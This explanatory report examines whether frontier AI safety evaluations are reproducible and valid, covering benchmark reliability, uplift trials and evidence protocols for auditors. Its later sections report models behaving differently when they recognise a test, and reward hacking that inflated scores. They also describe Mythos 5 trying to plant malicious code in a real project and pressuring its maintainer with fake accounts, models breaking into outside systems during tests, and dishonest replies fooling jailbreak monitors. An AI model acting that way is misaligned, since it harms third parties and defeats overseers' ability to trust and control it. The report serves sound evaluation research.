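Margins of error usually don't account for how the evaluator set up the test. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 frontier models. It reports that agents often handled real technical faults well, such as a service that failed to respond, but could fail or act differently when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. An auditor who paraphrases the developer's prompts may therefore be running a different test.

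An agent also needs a *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools, tracks its progress and turns its replies into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks and scored how well their rankings would hold up under different conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold scored between 0.935 and 0.994. Rankings of the models themselves, which should hold whichever scaffold is used, scored between 0.148 and 0.841.

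Their formula for the reliability of a model ranking shows why more tasks may not help:

reliability = *M* / (*M* + *T*/*t* + *S*/*s* + *R*/(*t* × *s*))

*M* is how much the models really differ, *T* is how much their relative strengths depend on the task, *S* is how much those strengths depend on the scaffold, and *R* is the remaining randomness. The evaluator uses *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds. If *M*, *T* and *S* are all 1 and *R* is 3.3, reliability is 0.64 with 50 tasks and two scaffolds. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.67, because adding tasks does not reduce *S*/*s*. Using four scaffolds with the same 50 tasks would raise it to 0.78.

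In the real data, adding unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097. Most of the benchmarks with published details had only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates for any single benchmark are rough. Whether a model crosses a safety threshold is probably even more sensitive to the scaffold than its ranking is, because a scaffold that adds ten points to every model's score leaves the ranking unchanged but could push several models over the threshold.

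Results also depend on how much effort evaluators put into elicitation. An auditor who spends a month refining prompts and tools will usually get more out of a model than one who spends a day. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a network of government AI institutes), warns that weak elicitation can make evaluators underestimate a model. It also warns that scores will be too high if evaluators tune their prompts too closely to the test questions. It advises them to tune on 70 to 80 per cent of the questions and use the rest only for the final result.

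Following that advice makes the final score less precise. An evaluator with 400 questions would have only 80 to 120 left for the final score, so the margin of error on a result of 50 per cent would grow from 5 points to between 9 and 11. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says a very large set of questions would not need so big a share for tuning.

Finally, the model may change between two tests. Most outsiders reach a frontier model through a company's servers, and the company can alter the software or configuration without changing the product's name. Different providers may also run the same model with different limits on how much text it can handle, or round its internal numbers more coarsely to save money. The network advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores and investigate large discrepancies. Small changes are harder to detect. If a change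 to the servers raised a model's true rate from 50 to 55 per cent, two tests on separate sets of 400 questions would usually not show a significant difference.

### What the official guidance asks for

NIST published a first draft of its voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST wrote in the accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". In July the international network was still citing the draft.

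The draft's three parts cover choosing what to measure, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. According to the Princeton researchers, it asks evaluators to document their settings, quantify uncertainty, share details of the evaluation and qualify their claims. Its statistical advice covers two sources of variation, the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test questions. It warns that the analysis may not account for others, such as the format of the prompt. The Princeton group, which ran each task five times in its own work, wanted NIST to go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement.

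The network's document builds on the draft and gives more specific advice to outside evaluators. The table lists the document's main requests beside the sources of variation.

| Source of variation | Do more test questions reduce it? | What the network asks evaluators to do |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | Yes | Run each question several times and record settings such as temperature |
| Choice of questions | Yes | Calculate beforehand how many they need, and report a margin of error |
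| Wording of prompts | No | Keep the prompts and log every change, with the reason for it |
| Scaffold | No | Consult other guidance |
| Elicitation effort | No | Tune on separate questions and record the settings they tried and discarded |
| Grader | No, if its errors are systematic | Use the same scoring rules for every model, and check an automated grader against human judgements |
| Changes to a hosted model | No | Record the model version, the provider and any known details of how the provider runs it |

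The network also asks evaluators to keep full logs of the model's replies and the grader's verdicts, and to record whether safeguards were on. It regards preregistration as best practice, which means that evaluators agree on the experiments and draft the report before testing. This would stop an auditor from choosing the cut-off for Model Y after seeing the score.

But the network limits its guidance to automated tests that already exist, mostly tests of what a model can do. It leaves out red-teaming, which produces most attack success rates. It also leaves out agents, although it thinks many of its practices apply to them. The hacking thresholds in company frameworks mostly concern models acting as agents. The guidance excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, which support claims about misalignment, and studies of how much a model helps people, which support claims about biological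 weapons. It doesn't cover how to interpret results either, so an evaluator who followed every recommendation would still have to decide what a score of 18 out of 100 meant for a threshold of 20.

Work under way may close some of these gaps. The network's members plan further guidance, particularly on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating uplift, the extra ability people gain from using AI.

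## Does a reproducible result measure the danger it is meant to measure?

A hundred auditors could give a model the same biology quiz at the same settings, all get a score of 52 per cent, and still not know whether the model could help someone make a weapon. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, explains that reliability is necessary but not enough, because a benchmark can produce the same score every time while missing much of what it is supposed to cover.

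*Construct validity* is whether a test measures the property it is said to measure. *External validity* is whether its results hold in the real world, outside the test. A quiz about laboratory methods has poor construct validity as a test of laboratory skill if a model can pass it from memory. A supervised laboratory exercise is a better test of skill, but it may have poor external validity if real attackers have more time, money or training than the participants. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to consider both, and notes that the EU's code of practice requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity as well as reproducibility.

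Many benchmarks have weaknesses in their design. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that 27 per cent of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using questions that are easy to get. Many of the benchmarks also had unclear or disputed definitions of what they measured.

### From a quiz to an attack

A multiple-choice score is several steps away from a real increase in what an attacker can do. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a benchmark of refusals, describes the steps in between. Knowledge tests measure what a model knows, applied tests give it research-like tasks, and uplift studies measure whether people perform better with AI than without it. Researchers tested mid-2025 models at several of these steps, and the models looked less dangerous in laboratory studies than in tests done on a computer.

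In the Virology Capabilities Test, the test-taker must pick every correct statement from a list. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026).

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) then tested people using such models. Fifty-seven biology novices were given difficult problems to solve on a computer, with access either to several models or only to the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outperformed experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score.

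*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help novices do biology in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus frontier models with some safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The preregistered main measure was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 per cent with models and 12 per cent without.

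This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. So few people finished that if models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36 per cent of the time. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

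The range in the on-screen study was 2.63 to 6.87, so the two ranges narrowly miss overlapping. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such estimates directly, and answering more questions correctly is different from keeping cells alive. An auditor with only the on-screen figure would therefore have no good way to convert it into a figure for laboratory work.

One popular explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only through practice. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this explanation against participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, the original analysis had recorded 56 people with models as requesting the right materials, but only 29 of them had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. Many of the 56 had also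 requested wrong materials and then used them. Only 12 finished the task, so the count of 56 had made it look as though most had failed at the bench.

The count of 56 requests was reproducible, but it measured what people asked for, not what they chose to use. With the corrected count, the success rate at the bench rises from 21 per cent to as much as 41 per cent, and more of the failures are attributed to the models' advice. Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift.

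No ethical experiment can test the last step, from the laboratory to an actual attack. Participants in the trial did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so an attacker would face obstacles that they did not. But they also worked alone and had only eight weeks. A single uplift figure cannot describe both lone attackers and organised groups. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that lone attackers will mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, whereas organised groups can pool their skills and act on the same information.

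Uplift studies of the same model can also give different figures. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anthropic measured an uplift of 1.82 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Opus 4.5 in expert trials, just below the threshold of 2 it had set in advance. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 from a controlled trial. A threshold of 2 therefore means little unless the developer also specifies the participants, the task and the scoring.

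### Why a low score may mean little

A high score on a fair test shows that a model has an ability, but a low score may only show that the testers failed to draw it out. In the on-screen study, models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the people with models never uploaded an image for analysis. Heavier users did no better, though, which suggests that effort alone does not make up for a lack of skill in using models.

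*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 decisions from real laboratory records. Each agent saw the records up to a certain point and had to choose what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had relevant knowledge they had not used. Auditors who all ran the test without hints could agree on a low score and wrongly conclude that the models lacked the knowledge.

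Hints can cause the opposite error if the claim is about novices. A hint from someone who knows the answer supplies judgement that a novice lacks, so the score would overstate how much a novice could get from the model. The right amount of elicitation depends on which attacker the claim is about, so the protocol has to specify that attacker.

### Training on the test, and for it

If a model has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 questions and can solve 40 per cent of the other 70, it will score 58. Every auditor who uses those questions will get 58, but on 100 new questions the model would score about 40.

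After Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, OpenAI tested it on newer software flaws in case it had memorised the benchmark's answers. Memorised answers make a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous abilities, which at least errs on the side of caution. On a test of safeguards, they can make it look safer than it is, because a model trained on the test's harmful requests could refuse every one of them and still answer new ones.

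People can also find the answers to benchmark questions. A few participants in the on-screen study discovered that questions from two public benchmarks were online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data early for one and asked participants not to look at the answers for the other.

A developer can make a measure misleading without training on the test questions. If a release depends on the refusal rate, staff can raise it by teaching the model to refuse anything that mentions a virus. That would frustrate biologists but hardly slow an attacker who used different words. Evaluators may also be tempted to measure the wrong thing. The international network warns that automated grading favours properties a machine can easily score, which may then replace the property that matters.

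The models' replies can also mislead a grader. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an experiment in which dishonest replies from frontier models fooled all the tested monitors that checked output for jailbreaks. Auditors who used the same one of those monitors could have agreed on the wrong score.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass every test it recognises. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Vishwarupe and colleagues quote, concluded that models now "distinguish between evaluation and deployment contexts and alter their behaviour accordingly", and that reliable safety testing before release had become harder.

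Transluce's August 2026 experiment on how models treat different users measured a related effect. For *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models 280 user identities, divided equally among well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and members of the public. The models learned who the user was from details such as an email address and a short note about the person's job, then did four kinds of task unrelated to the user's identity.

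Compared with members of the public, well-known people in AI made Claude 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve hard problems. Claude also graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale, and it reasoned before answering 4 percentage points more often when predicting its own behaviour. The frequency of outright refusals did not change on average. Shifts this small would rarely change an audit's verdict.

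The effects were larger for some individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. When the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender, Claude was 14 points more likely to treat them as suspicious.

In a comparison of 24 models from six families, Askell's name made 22 less confident, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. The models' written reasoning is becoming less useful for detecting this effect. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned who the user was in 30 per cent of its reasoning traces, but the latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3 per cent. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63 per cent. Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in these scenarios, but they worry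 that models could learn to hide abilities from particular people.

Anthropic also looks inside its models for signs that they recognise a test. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, it found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. The figures for three earlier models ranged from 32 to 36 per cent. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, readers can't tell whether to adjust the audit's other results up or down.

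### The UK institute's replay

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards switched off, a hacking exercise with internet access. The model went beyond the exercise when it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

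AISI then investigated whether the behaviour was a fluke. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which no action could reach the real internet. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave for not doing so.

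| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
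| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models seem to have improved greatly after Mythos 5. But the newer models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that their alignment was being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 per cent of runs. The improvement could therefore come from better behaviour or from better detection of the test, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit it to alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

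By a rough calculation, the second explanation could account for the whole improvement only if the model recognised the test in almost every run. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test but attacks 60 per cent of the time when it doesn't. To have an overall rate of 0.3 per cent, like that of Mythos 5.1, it would have to recognise the test in 99.5 per cent of runs. That seems unlikely, so better training probably explains at least part of the improvement. Still, models can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions in their reasoning can't show how often they do.

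Astra's result may instead overstate the danger. In 89 per cent of runs, Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. A model that thinks its victims are imaginary may attack more readily than it would in the real world. But during the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

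The two scores of zero also have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly did not attack because it classified an attack as harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly did not attack because it ran into practical obstacles or predicted that it would, so it might attack in an easier scenario. A second team could reproduce both scores and still be wrong to treat the models as equally safe.

### What evaluators can do

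A *human baseline*, the score that people get on the same test, makes a model's score easier to interpret. Frontier models score about 52 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than double the expert score of about 22 per cent. But the choice of baseline affects the conclusion. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices using a new model, Beam, scored 0.4 on average, while novices using an existing model, Kimi K3, scored 6.6. This suggests that Beam adds little to the help already available, but a developer could make a dangerous model look safe in the same way by comparing it with a more dangerous one. The result was also not statistically significant, and the developer treats it as one piece of evidence among several.

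Trials with people are also slow. When the laboratory trial began, its models included Claude Opus 4. By the time Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6.

Evaluators can also test the same claim by a second method. In another part of the replay, Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the July exercise in simulation, after adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. When asked directly, Mythos 5 more often said that an attack would harm a real person as they added evidence. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 pieces of evidence. Auditors who used only the questions would have been reassured. However, two methods can share a weakness, as these did by relying on simulation. If they disagree, someone still has to decide which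 one tests the claim more directly.

*Held-out items* are questions that the test's makers keep private so that models can't learn the answers in training. Reilly and colleagues built theirs from laboratory records that were unlikely to be on the internet. This protects against memorisation, but a model may still recognise that it is taking a test. Private questions are also hard for outsiders to inspect, and suitable records are scarce. With only 20 tasks, the margin of error around Astra's score ran from 34 to 48 per cent. Realistic material can help with construct validity too. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because charts chosen for scientific papers may lack the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work.

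Another option is to check how models behave in real use. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Steinhardt of Transluce objected that random sampling does not let anyone anticipate new problems. That is a serious drawback when the harm would be catastrophic.

Large searches of records can also miss incidents, as Anthropic found when it looked for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, overlooked a set that contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, largely from tests and training, and found no further cases as severe. Searching customers' conversations on that scale would raise privacy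 questions.

Developers can limit their claims to what their tests support. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of safeguards for biology assistants, does this well by listing the real-world outcome as "not measured" and making no claim to have reduced biological risk. A careful claim based on the laboratory trial would be that novices with mid-2025 models did not complete the core tasks significantly more often than novices with only the internet, in a trial that could easily have missed a doubling of the odds. An auditor could check every part of that claim, but a government could not use it to determine whether today's models can help a trained group build a weapon. A developer that needs to answer that question will be tempted to stretch the claim.

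## What evidence would let two auditors reach the same conclusion?

Two auditors who disagree about a model may have judged different claims, tested different versions of the model, or counted the same results in different ways. They can avoid most of these disagreements by following the same evidence protocol, a written procedure that specifies what evidence they collect, how they score it, and what they keep for later checking. Since 2025, evaluators, researchers and companies have proposed parts of such a protocol, which together make seven steps.

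### The protocol, step by step

A hypothetical example can show what each step prevents. Model X passes its test if it succeeds in at most eight of 300 simulated break-ins.

The auditors begin by listing the claims. For each claim, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that the developer state the scope, the evidence needed to judge it and any known source of uncertainty. Without a list, one auditor may judge whether Model X met its criterion while the other judges whether it "poses low cyber risk". They will seem to disagree when they have answered different questions. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* also advises evaluators to name the context of use, because some tests represent a typical user and others a skilled or malicious one.

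Even a narrow claim about ability can be ambiguous. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes what a model can do when evaluators try hard to draw it out, how well safeguards resist attack, and how models compare under equal conditions. An evaluator who wants to know everything Model X can do should give it the best tools available, but one comparing it with Model Y may need to give both models the same tools. The two evaluators would probably report different success rates for Model X, and both could be right.

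The auditors then *fix the criteria and scoring before anyone knows the results*. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI uses as an example, shows how much a scoring decision can matter. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long they take humans. On a first count, GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of its successes came from "reward hacking", or getting credit through a shortcut without doing the intended work. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

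Suppose Model X succeeds ten times, but in two of them it found a copy of the marked file that the testers had left in an open folder by mistake. An auditor who counts all ten successes will fail the model, and one who discards those two will pass it. A rule written beforehand would determine which successes count, but nobody can foresee every shortcut. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a preregistration protocol, lets evaluators depart from their plan if they document and justify the change. A second auditor could then see that somebody discarded two successes after learning that ten would fail the model.

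The protocol also has to *identify the exact model and its safeguards*, because a product name is not precise enough. In a worked example, Vishwarupe and colleagues identify the model by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file of weights that changes if any weight changes. They also propose that developers state which version they tested (such as a launch candidate or one with its refusals relaxed), in what environment, and with which monitoring and filters. Without these details, one auditor might test Model X with its filters on and another with them off, and each would think the other had made a mistake.

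During the tests, the auditors record the prompts, settings, transcripts and grader. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on its model o3. OpenAI had changed the questions in a published test of laboratory protocols from multiple-choice to open-ended, to make the test harder and more realistic. An outsider who ran the published version would have unknowingly given the model an easier test.

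The record should also state how much effort went into the test, including the token budget. Otherwise, two auditors with different budgets would report different abilities for the same model. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI advises evaluators to describe such a result as a lower bound.

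Full transcripts let a second auditor rescore a test without running it again, so any remaining disagreement must be about the scoring. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) relied on such records in *RECLAIM*, which tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of 100 machine-learning papers. Their automated grader treated each agent's final report as an unverified claim and traced every number to the run that produced it, so an agent that copied the right number from the paper scored zero. Auditors could check the numbers in a developer's system card the same way.

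Next, the auditors *log exclusions and failed runs*. Suppose the simulation crashes in 20 of Model X's 300 attempts, and the model succeeds in eight of the other 280. One auditor counts each crash as a failed break-in and passes the model. Another repeats the 20 attempts, sees one more success, and fails the model. Under Model X's criterion, an unfinished test is not a pass, but the criterion doesn't specify whether a few crashed attempts make a test unfinished. Salunkhe and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem. Four of their 400 runs never started, and they calculated the overall success rate from all 400. They published both totals, so a reader can work out that leaving out the four would have changed the rate by about a fifth of a percentage point.

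The auditors must also record the reasoning that leads from the result to the verdict. Two auditors may accept that Model X succeeded six times but disagree about whether it is safe, because one thinks a skilled attacker would do much better than the scripts. If both write down their reasoning, they can see that they disagree about how much an attacker gains by improvising, which they could test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside reviews of this kind of reasoning, in which reviewers look for faults such as treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence, using only favourable data, and arguing in a circle.

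Finally, *a second team re-performs a sample* of the tests. This prevents disputes about whether the first team did what it reported. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors seldom repeat everything and mostly choose results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. These choices are sensible, but a developer could predict them and take extra care with only those tests, so the second team should add some at random. Finding no errors in the sample doesn't prove that the other results are correct. If five of a developer's 100 results are wrong, a random sample of 20 will miss all five about 32 per cent of the time.

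A failed re-performance is also hard to interpret. In the *RECLAIM* experiment, the best agent reproduced only 41 per cent of the results, even when a paper's code, data and model weights had been released. The other 59 per cent were not necessarily wrong. Failed attempts used an average of 29 per cent of their computing budget, so the agents often gave up early, and Salunkhe and colleagues did not test the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. They cite an earlier effort in which people reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code. The protocol should therefore specify who investigates when a second team gets a different answer, and what happens to the claim in the meantime.

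The second team can sometimes get test details before they are published. Several developers already share many details of their tests with outside bodies such as government AI safety institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

### What five proposals require and omit

No single proposal covers all seven steps. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM as a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary of who did an evaluation and under what conditions. AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes as a network of independent organisations working in the public interest. SecureBio, which evaluates biological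 risks, helped write AEF-1 and has published an account of how it applies the standard. The table compares STREAM, Audit Cards and AEF-1 with OpenAI's playbook and the Frontier Model Forum's report.

| Proposal | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | 28 items on the threat, the test and its grading, elicitation, results, comparison with people, and interpretation | Whether the test is any good, other kinds of test, and re-performance |
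| Audit Cards | Who the auditors are, what they tested and how, their access, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work | Detailed reporting rules for each kind of test, and who should see the card |
| AEF-1, as SecureBio describes it | Sufficient access, conflicts of interest, the evaluator's control over methods and conclusions, disclosure, and redaction | Rules for scoring a test or reaching a verdict |
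| OpenAI's playbook | The type of claim, the tested system, budget, elicitation, and checks for distorted results | Misalignment, and the evaluator's payment and right to publish |
| Frontier Model Forum's report | Repeating tests, reviewing methods and reasoning, independent testing, and specialist help | Any binding requirement, since it describes what companies do |

STREAM comes closest to the protocol for an individual test. A developer that follows it reports how often human graders agreed. If a model did the grading, the developer reports whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other automated graders. The developer also states what results would have shown its conclusion wrong, whether it registered those conditions in advance, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed. If Anthropic had answered these questions for its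 CB-2 verdict, readers would know what results would have changed it.

McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. A developer could fully describe a useless test and still satisfy all the relevant items. McCaslin and colleagues also accept that some details are too dangerous to publish. The developer would give those details to an independent party, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that party in the report.

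Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). They found that evaluators described their tests much more fully than their own working conditions and background. The average score was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for their access and resources and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. Three of the 20 reports described the evaluators' background. Reporting may have improved since then. A high score also doesn't mean that an evaluation was good. For example, evaluators could get full marks for review by disclosing that they had no independent review and giving a reason.

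OpenAI's playbook adds little on those weak points because it concentrates on technical matters, which it covers well. OpenAI wants evaluators to look for reward hacking, refusals, memorised answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance, and to explain how any confirmed cases changed the score. In one example, the evaluator Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by suggesting that high scores might block its release. Reassuringly, the model still answered correctly. But in 52 per cent of those samples, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison samples. An auditor who saw only the scores would therefore be more confident than one who also read the reasoning.

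OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its coding agent. A common baseline would make different evaluators' results easier to compare, but attackers can build better tools. The UK AI Security Institute used Codex to build a custom attack program against GPT-5.5 and found a single jailbreak that worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. The playbook's largest omission is misalignment. OpenAI thinks this area needs more work before anyone can recommend methods.

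The AEF-1 standard fills some of the gaps on independence. SecureBio discloses whether a developer paid for an assessment, refuses funding that depends on the result, and states publicly when it had too little access to judge a model properly. It also goes beyond the standard by withholding some of its questions from every outside organisation, but this means no second team can repeat that part of the assessment. A government institute could hold a sealed copy of the questions to make a repeat possible, though SecureBio would have to relax its rule against sharing them.

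If two evaluators combined AEF-1's rules on independence with the playbook's technical checks and reported the results in STREAM's format, readers could compare their reports line by line. The evaluators could still reach opposite verdicts on the same numbers, because none of the five proposals specifies what level of danger is unacceptable.

### When the evidence is secret

Some of the material a second auditor needs is dangerous to publish. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure for conference papers, each supporting a claim of a different strength.

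*Public* disclosure is the default. The authors release the prompts, code, scoring rules and model version so that anyone can repeat the test, and the claim is given full weight. *Controlled* disclosure applies when publication would create a material risk. A confidential panel examines the evidence, and the public gets a summary, the reasons for any redactions, and the panel's opinion on whether the evidence supports the claim. The claim then has strong but qualified support. *Restricted* disclosure applies when even a confidential panel can't see the evidence. The authors must then explain why and limit the claim to what they can show.

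They call this last rule "right-scaling". If no outsider could see the evidence on Model X, the developer could write that its staff had run tests and had not changed their release plans, but not that the tests justified the release. The rule will sometimes weaken a claim that is true and well supported. But an outsider can't tell a developer with excellent secret evidence from one with none, so giving both the same limited credit seems right.

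An invented example shows how controlled disclosure would work. A developer claims that its model, Frontier-7B, stays below a threshold for help with weapons on 2,400 prompts. The panel receives the prompts, the grader's instructions, the score for each prompt and the reason for the threshold. It finds the claim "adequately supported within the stated scope", with three caveats. The automated grader disagreed with the majority of human graders on about 8 per cent of a 200-prompt sample, and the developer had not allowed for this in its threshold calculation. The developer had also not tested the model as an agent or checked whether it behaved differently because it detected the test.

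If the 8 per cent held for the whole set, human graders would change about 190 of the 2,400 verdicts. That might not matter for a model far below the threshold, but it could reverse the conclusion for a model just under it. The panel did not state how far the model was from the threshold, so another panel could reasonably have refused approval. Controlled review assures readers that qualified people have examined the evidence, but "adequately supported", like "safe enough", needs a criterion.

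Authors might choose a higher level of secrecy than they need, so Vishwarupe and colleagues would let reviewers challenge the choice. They estimate that a panel would spend 40 to 60 hours on each paper and would start with at most five papers per conference. Companies publish most of their safety claims in their own documents, and conferences cannot make them narrow those claims. An auditor could still apply the same rule by giving no opinion on any claim whose evidence it was not allowed to see.

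### Access and redaction

Auditors also need to agree on what they may see and publish. In September 2026 Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators about the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Krywko reports that Anthropic would keep the right to redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable.

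Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, thinks a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards, the emerita law professor, expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Some redaction seems unavoidable, since a report that explained how to defeat Anthropic's biology safeguards would be dangerous to publish. But Edwards's concern is valid, because Anthropic's limits on redaction don't settle whether the company could remove a passage that is both commercially sensitive and unfavourable, such as one explaining that a proprietary filter fails against a simple trick.

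SecureBio similarly lets developers see its reports before publication and point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to conceal a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. When SecureBio removes something, it states whether the removal materially affects its conclusions. A stronger safeguard would be to let someone other than the developer settle disputed redactions. Brundage and colleagues suggest independent mediation for disputes about access, which could also cover redaction. They also want the company's board, and in some cases regulators, to receive the full report. A second auditor would need it too, because auditors who read differently redacted versions may disagree about evidence that only one of them has seen.

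Even when nothing is redacted, a company and an auditor could easily disagree about how much access is necessary, particularly after the auditor has found something worrying. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop frontier models, would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary". Brundage and colleagues want deep access, though in proportion to the risk and the confidence that the audit should provide. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing in advance to give evaluators the same access as senior staff who do similar work, which would make it harder for a developer to restrict access halfway through. But nobody can list in advance everything an evaluator will need, and a developer that controls the evaluators' notes and records could still undermine their independence.

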